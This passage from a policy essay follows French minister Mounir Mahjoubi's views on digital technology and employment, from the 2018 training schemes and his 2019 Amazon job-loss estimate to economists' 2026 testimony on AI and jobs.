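No March 2018 statement by Mahjoubi has been found on either report or on what Macron's strategy would mean for work. He was involved in AI policy at the time. Villani told the Assemblée nationale hearing that he and Mahjoubi had held long discussions about working with Quebec. But any comparison of Mahjoubi's views with Villani's chapter has to use what Mahjoubi said in autumn 2017, before he could have read the chapter.

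Mahjoubi and Villani broadly agreed on whether jobs would be destroyed or transformed. Both were sure that most of the effect would be on the content of jobs, or at least that existing jobs would change, and both refused to endorse a number. Mahjoubi was blunter about losses, telling the Senate that some jobs were "destined to disappear", and he was willing to imagine a society without enough jobs for everyone. Villani was more specific about who was at risk, namely cleaners, warehouse workers and others in manual jobs that required few qualifications.

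Villani and Mahjoubi also agreed that training should reach far beyond engineers. The AI technicians Villani proposed, with three years of study, resemble the network technicians Mahjoubi wanted. They differed on how to choose trainees and what to teach them. The Grande École du Numérique took motivated people and prepared them for local vacancies. Villani wanted the state to seek out people in jobs exposed to automation, and he distrusted courses built around vacancies.

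Mahjoubi's approach is more likely to get someone a job this year. Villani's warning was mainly about the education system, and it applies less to a six-month course because the course costs much less to repeat than a degree. Still, Mahjoubi himself said that digital expertise goes out of date very fast, which is a reason to teach some of the general skills Villani had in mind.

Mahjoubi and Villani differed most clearly over who should pay. Mahjoubi relied on the state's €15 billion and on employers who would take on the trainees, with better unemployment benefit for people between jobs. Villani thought the existing way of funding training would stop working as profits moved to firms with few employees. He also wanted the lab to support local trials of new kinds of income, including a basic income, only months after Mahjoubi had told the Senate that the question of a universal income did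 not arise. Villani rejected a robot tax, which Mahjoubi did not mention.

Mahjoubi and Villani both hoped that AI would improve working conditions. Mahjoubi expected computers to relieve civil servants of repetitive tasks and give them more time for the public, a fair example of what Villani meant by good complementarity. But Villani spent much of his chapter on the danger that employees would take orders from machines, and no statement by Mahjoubi on that danger has been found. When Gay asked him in the Senate about using AI to shorten working hours, he answered by talking about skills and unemployment benefit.

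Mahjoubi also said nothing about the role of unions, although he had once been a CFDT representative. Villani wanted unions to help run the lab, define good complementarity and negotiate over new technology, and Benhamou and Janin also thought that firms would have to adapt through talks with their staff. In 2017 Mahjoubi described only one practical arrangement, which was with companies. He and Pénicaud had asked them how many people they would hire. Pénicaud was responsible for labour law and relations with the unions, which may be why Mahjoubi didn't discuss either subject.

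## From April 2018: later statements, the Amazon study and evidence on French jobs

Mahjoubi's public record on the future of work is thin after March 2018. For his last year in office, it consists mainly of two short statements about training courses. He gave his fullest account of how a technology company can destroy jobs in November 2019, after leaving the government, in a study of Amazon he published as a deputy for Paris.

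### Ten thousand digital courses

On 5 April 2018, Mahjoubi and Pénicaud went to Roubaix, in northern France, to launch 10,000 training places in digital trades, a scheme Mahjoubi had described to deputies the previous October. Syntec Numérique, in *Lancement du Plan « 10 000 formations aux métiers du numérique »* (2018), praised the plan's ambition and asked the government to keep going. IBM, Accenture, Capgemini and several other companies pledged to hire trainees at the end of their courses, according to UP' Magazine's *Lancement des 10 000 formations aux métiers du numérique*.

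In his statement at the launch, published in English by UP' Magazine, Mahjoubi returned to his theme of the previous autumn. He said France had to accompany the digital transformation "in order not to be subjected to it", and that digital technology was an asset because the sector was hiring. He now talked about preparing people for "the transitions that will come", which is a smaller aim than controlling the pace of change, as he had discussed in the Senate, and one that a training programme can serve.

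The courses were for jobseekers who had left secondary school without a baccalauréat. In the Assemblée nationale's *Formation*, the labour ministry replied to a deputy that the Grande École du Numérique and the national employment service would each provide half of them. The ministry had raised the usual length from 400 hours to 800. At 35 hours a week, that is about 23 weeks, just short of the six months Mahjoubi had told the Senate a technician would need.

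His second statement accompanied the results of the call for courses. Ludomag published it without a date, but it gives the title he held after the 2018 reshuffle. He said the Grande École du Numérique trained people for a future that was not reserved for an elite. The school had approved 347 new courses out of 855 applications, and Pénicaud expected the new courses to train 12,000 people. If every trainee found a digital job, they would fill 15% of the 80,000 vacant digital posts, but meet only a small part of the shortage of several hundred thousand technicians that Mahjoubi had described to the Senate.

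Samia Ghozlane, the school's director, told Ludomag that training bodies had too often set up courses only after employers needed the skills. A start-up subsidy now covered part of the financial risk, so they could begin earlier. This partly answers Villani's objection to courses built around current vacancies, provided the training bodies guess correctly which trades will be hiring.

### Two summits and little on jobs

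Technology executives discussed the future of work in workshops at Macron's Tech for Good summit in Paris on 23 May 2018. No statement by Mahjoubi at the summit has been found.

His other interventions on AI that year were about industry and data. On 18 September he called on companies to pool their data, because one farm's data are worth very little until they are combined with data from many others (Secrétariat d'État chargé du numérique's *Intelligence Artificielle* (2018)). He also co-chaired the digital arm of the national industry council, which aimed to modernise French factories faster. The council's press file, *Transformer notre industrie par le numérique*, counted 132 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in France, against 185 in Italy and 309 in Germany, and treated the gap as one France should close. Macron had made the same comparison when Krabal asked him about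 a robot tax. In January 2019, the consultancy Wavestone (2019) described Mahjoubi's hopes that better use of data would simplify life for citizens, companies and public employees, and improve the state's performance.

On 6 December 2018 he attended a G7 conference on AI in Montreal. He and Justin Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, announced plans for an international panel of experts on AI (McIntyre, 2018, *Canada and France plan an international panel for ethical AI*). Trudeau also announced an investment that he said would create more than 16,000 Canadian jobs. The conference had a session on the future of work, but no remarks by Mahjoubi there have been found either.

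Benhamou, who had co-written the study Mahjoubi commissioned, also co-wrote the discussion paper for that session with four others. In *Skills for the Modern Economy*, Metta, Maresca and colleagues (2018) expected AI to affect support work in every sector, including skilled work, and wrote that change was coming much faster than in the past and left little time for retraining. Their example was machine translation, which had gone from research to production in two years. Nine months earlier, Benhamou and Janin had thought a massive and radical transformation "not very credible". The translation example shows how fast a technology can reach the market, but employers may take much longer to reorganise work around it.

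### The labour ministry's forecast

Pénicaud's ministry gave the most explicit government forecast of the period in the same reply that described the 10,000 courses. Frédérique Lardet, a deputy from Macron's party, had cited a World Economic Forum study that predicted the loss of 75 million jobs worldwide and the creation of 133 million. The study also ranked France last for the training its workers would need, an average of 105 days each, compared with 83 in Switzerland.

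The ministry, not Mahjoubi, replied on 18 December 2018. It said that 50% of French jobs would be transformed within ten years, that 10 to 20% would be created, and that automation and digital services threatened another 10 to 20%.

With about 27 million people in work at the time, these ranges allow a net loss of 2.7 million jobs if France creates 10% and loses 20%, or a net gain of 2.7 million if it creates 20% and loses 10%. The outcome could be better still if some of the threatened jobs survive. In the middle of both ranges, the net change is zero, but about four million jobs disappear and another four million open up, and the people who lose their jobs may not be able to do the new ones.

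The ministry gave no source for its percentages. The 50% figure matches the COE's rough estimate from 2017, but the ministry stated it as a certainty.

The ministry also said that 40% of workers without a baccalauréat were in occupations at high risk of automation, compared with 5% of graduates. That explains why it reserved the courses for people with few qualifications. A September 2018 law had created a separate scheme, Pro-A, that let people already in work retrain while keeping their contract and pay. Villani had wanted people to get more help of this kind before they lost their jobs.

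### How Mahjoubi counted Amazon's jobs

Mahjoubi clashed with Amazon before he left office. He had spent six months working with the company on a charter for online retailers, and when Amazon did not come to sign it, he told the Assemblée nationale that he was angry.

Mahjoubi estimated in *Amazon : vers l'infini et Pôle emploi !* (2019), roughly "to infinity and the job centre", that Amazon had caused a net loss of 7,900 full-time jobs in France. Amazon did not publish its French sales, so he started with an estimate of €6.6 billion for 2018 from the market researcher Kantar, based on 12,000 consumers. Without VAT, that is €5.5 billion. About half came from Amazon itself and half from other companies selling on its Marketplace.

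He then assumed that physical shops lost a euro of sales for every euro spent on Amazon. According to national statistics, shops selling comparable goods had one full-time job for every €272,000 of sales. He divided Amazon's sales by that figure to calculate how many shop jobs they would have supported.

| | Sales before VAT | Shop jobs lost | Jobs created | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own sales | €2.83 billion | 10,412 | 4,737 | 5,675 |
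| Marketplace sellers | €2.67 billion | 9,827 | 7,600 | 2,227 |
| Total | €5.50 billion | 20,239 | 12,337 | about 7,900 |

The 4,737 jobs come from the accounts of Amazon's French logistics subsidiary. Mahjoubi reached the 7,600 figure by converting into full-time posts the 10,000 jobs that Amazon claimed Marketplace sellers had created. Amazon had not explained that claim.

The weakest assumption is that shops would otherwise have made all of Amazon's sales. Some customers would have gone to another website. Leaving aside any jobs lost at rival sites, the net loss on his figures disappears if shops would have made only 61% of the sales. A shop that loses a tenth of its customers still needs somebody at the till, so jobs may not fall in proportion to sales, at least until the shop closes.

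His count of Amazon's own jobs leaves out nearly 900 posts in the company's other French subsidiaries and the 7,500 agency workers it planned to use around Christmas 2018. If each agency worker stayed for two months, which is only a guess, they would add the equivalent of 1,250 full-time jobs over the year. Counting both groups would cut the net loss to under 6,000 jobs.

The net loss could also be larger. Mahjoubi points out that most Marketplace sellers have other customers and would survive without Amazon. If the Marketplace had created no jobs, the net loss would be about 15,500. But some of these sellers may be shops themselves, in which case their Amazon sales are not lost to shops. The safest conclusion is that Amazon needs far fewer people than shops do to sell the same amount, while the net loss of 7,900 jobs is much less certain.

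### Automation, competition and the people in the warehouse

Mahjoubi argues that Amazon takes sales from shops but replaces only some of the jobs lost, because its productivity is high. He attributes this productivity to strict management, extensive automation and a "dehumanisation" of commercial relations. He notes that Amazon had 17% of the French online market for manufactured goods, against 7% for its nearest rival, but does not treat its size as a separate cause. The calculation cannot show how much of the productivity gap comes from automation. Even without robots, a warehouse would need fewer staff than a chain of shops because it has no customers to serve.

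Mahjoubi wrote that Amazon treated its order pickers as robots and would one day replace them with autonomous machines. This was a specific example of his earlier statement to the Senate that some jobs would disappear.

He also took up working conditions, which had concerned Villani much more than him. He cited an audit of Amazon's Montélimar warehouse based on accounts from 256 employees, 44% of whom had seen a doctor about a work-related problem. In 2017, absence through illness or accidents had reached between 6.1% and 9.8%, above the usual warning level of 4.5%.

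The study partly departs from what he said in office. He still called the growth of online shopping "an excellent thing" and wanted small French firms to share in it. But his remedy in 2017 had been training and unemployment benefit. In 2019 he instead asked shoppers to choose better and pointed them to a directory of small firms for their Christmas presents. He proposed no training for shop workers who lost their jobs.

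Mahjoubi urged small firms to go digital in 2017 without discussing whether this could reduce employment. His own figures show that marketplace sellers had one job for every €351,000 of sales, so each job they gained corresponded to 1.3 lost in shops. If that productivity is typical of small online retailers, moving sales from the high street to these retailers' websites would still reduce employment, though less than moving them to Amazon.

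No reply from Amazon to the study has been found. Frédéric Duval, the head of Amazon France, took part in a discussion of physical and online shops at the Assemblée on 11 December 2019, a few weeks after the study appeared. The Assemblée nationale's *Demain, quelles complémentarités entre le commerce physique et le commerce en ligne* (2019) refers readers to a video and gives no transcript. Amazon usually makes its case by citing the jobs it creates. Amazon (2026) claims to have more than 25,000 permanent employees in France, up from 9,300 in 2019, and to support more than 100,000 jobs in total. Amazon does not subtract jobs lost elsewhere from either figure, so neither bears on Mahjoubi's argument.

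Mouradian and Kuhanathan (2020) reached a similar conclusion to Mahjoubi's about online shopping as a whole. In *En marche vers la casse de l'emploi*, they estimated that it had destroyed 80,000 more French jobs than it created between 2009 and 2018. They wrote the study for Leïla Chaibi, a left-wing member of the European Parliament.

### What economists told deputies in 2026

All of Mahjoubi's statements in this period predate generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request. *Pour une intelligence artificielle au service de l'intérêt général* (Meyer and Tordeux Bitker, 2025), an opinion for France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council, includes "creation, suppression, transformation" in the title of its chapter on employment. Mahjoubi had named the same possibilities in the Senate, and the question since then has been how much of each to expect.

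On 8 April 2026 the Assemblée's social affairs committee put that question to three economists. Simon Bunel, of the Banque de France and the École normale supérieure, had the most direct evidence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Effets structurels prévisibles de l'intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l'emploi* (2026), he said that higher productivity had led companies that adopted AI before 2021 to increase employment in jobs the software did not target, while employment in the targeted jobs had fallen.

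This supports Mahjoubi's expectation only in part. AI did not eliminate most jobs at the companies that used it, but some of the adjustment came through fewer jobs of a particular kind, as well as through changes in what people did. As with Amazon, the effect on total employment is hard to assess, because a company that becomes more productive may grow by taking customers from its rivals, so its new jobs may not be new jobs for France. Bunel warned that companies slow to adopt AI would suffer against competitors that used it, and thought France's delay might lead to the worst outcome for employment. *L'entreprise « 5.0 »*, a Senate report by Michallet and Garnier, likewise treats AI as mainly a matter of competitiveness. Mahjoubi had made much the same argument about small firms in 2017.

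Forecasts still varied at least as widely as they had then. Bunel said estimates of the share of jobs exposed in developed economies ranged from 5 to 60%, and stressed that exposed jobs would not necessarily disappear. Laure Baquero, a forecaster at Unedic, which manages unemployment insurance, attributed the differences to how forecasters classified occupations and to their assumptions about what generative AI could do and what society would accept.

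Danielle Simonnet, a deputy from the ecologist group, pointed out that most of the occupations in Frey and Osborne's Oxford forecast still existed in 2026. That counts against the most literal reading of the forecast, but an occupation can survive with far fewer people in it. Olivier Fayssat, a right-wing deputy, gave the example of notaries. He said a notary will still have to take responsibility for each deed, but an office with ten clerks may need only one, and it will not have ten times as many deeds to prepare.

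Some companies had already cut jobs. Simonnet cited Onclusive, a media-monitoring company that had cut half its posts in France. Bunel replied more generally that AI can be a good excuse for a struggling company that wants to cut jobs anyway, so announcements of such cuts are weak evidence on their own.

The clearest change since Mahjoubi's time is which workers are exposed. Axelle Arquié, an economist at the research centre CEPII and founder of an observatory of threatened and emerging jobs, said that AI now mainly threatened white-collar workers because it could do complex tasks involving reasoning and creativity. Newer systems could take over whole processes, though companies had barely deployed them by April 2026. She thought young people might feel the effect first, since companies unsure of a new technology start by hiring less, but she said the data were contested.

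If she is right, the labour ministry's 2018 view that the least qualified were most at risk no longer describes the main danger, and the prospects of the digital trades Mahjoubi wanted people to move into have also changed. Web development was a shortage occupation when he launched the 10,000 courses, but Michallet and Garnier list writing code among the things generative AI can do. Somebody who retrained as a developer in 2018 may have had several good years of work, but Villani's warning about training people for current vacancies looks stronger than it did then.

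Arquié told the deputies that training alone would not be enough to manage the transition. When factories closed in the past, new occupations appeared, but the factory workers who lost their jobs did not become data scientists. Baquero added that new jobs may require other skills, open in another region, or come too late for the people who need them. Mahjoubi had wanted better unemployment benefit to cover the time between jobs, but Arquié said the state would have to pay more benefit just as it lost the tax revenue from the well-paid jobs that had disappeared.
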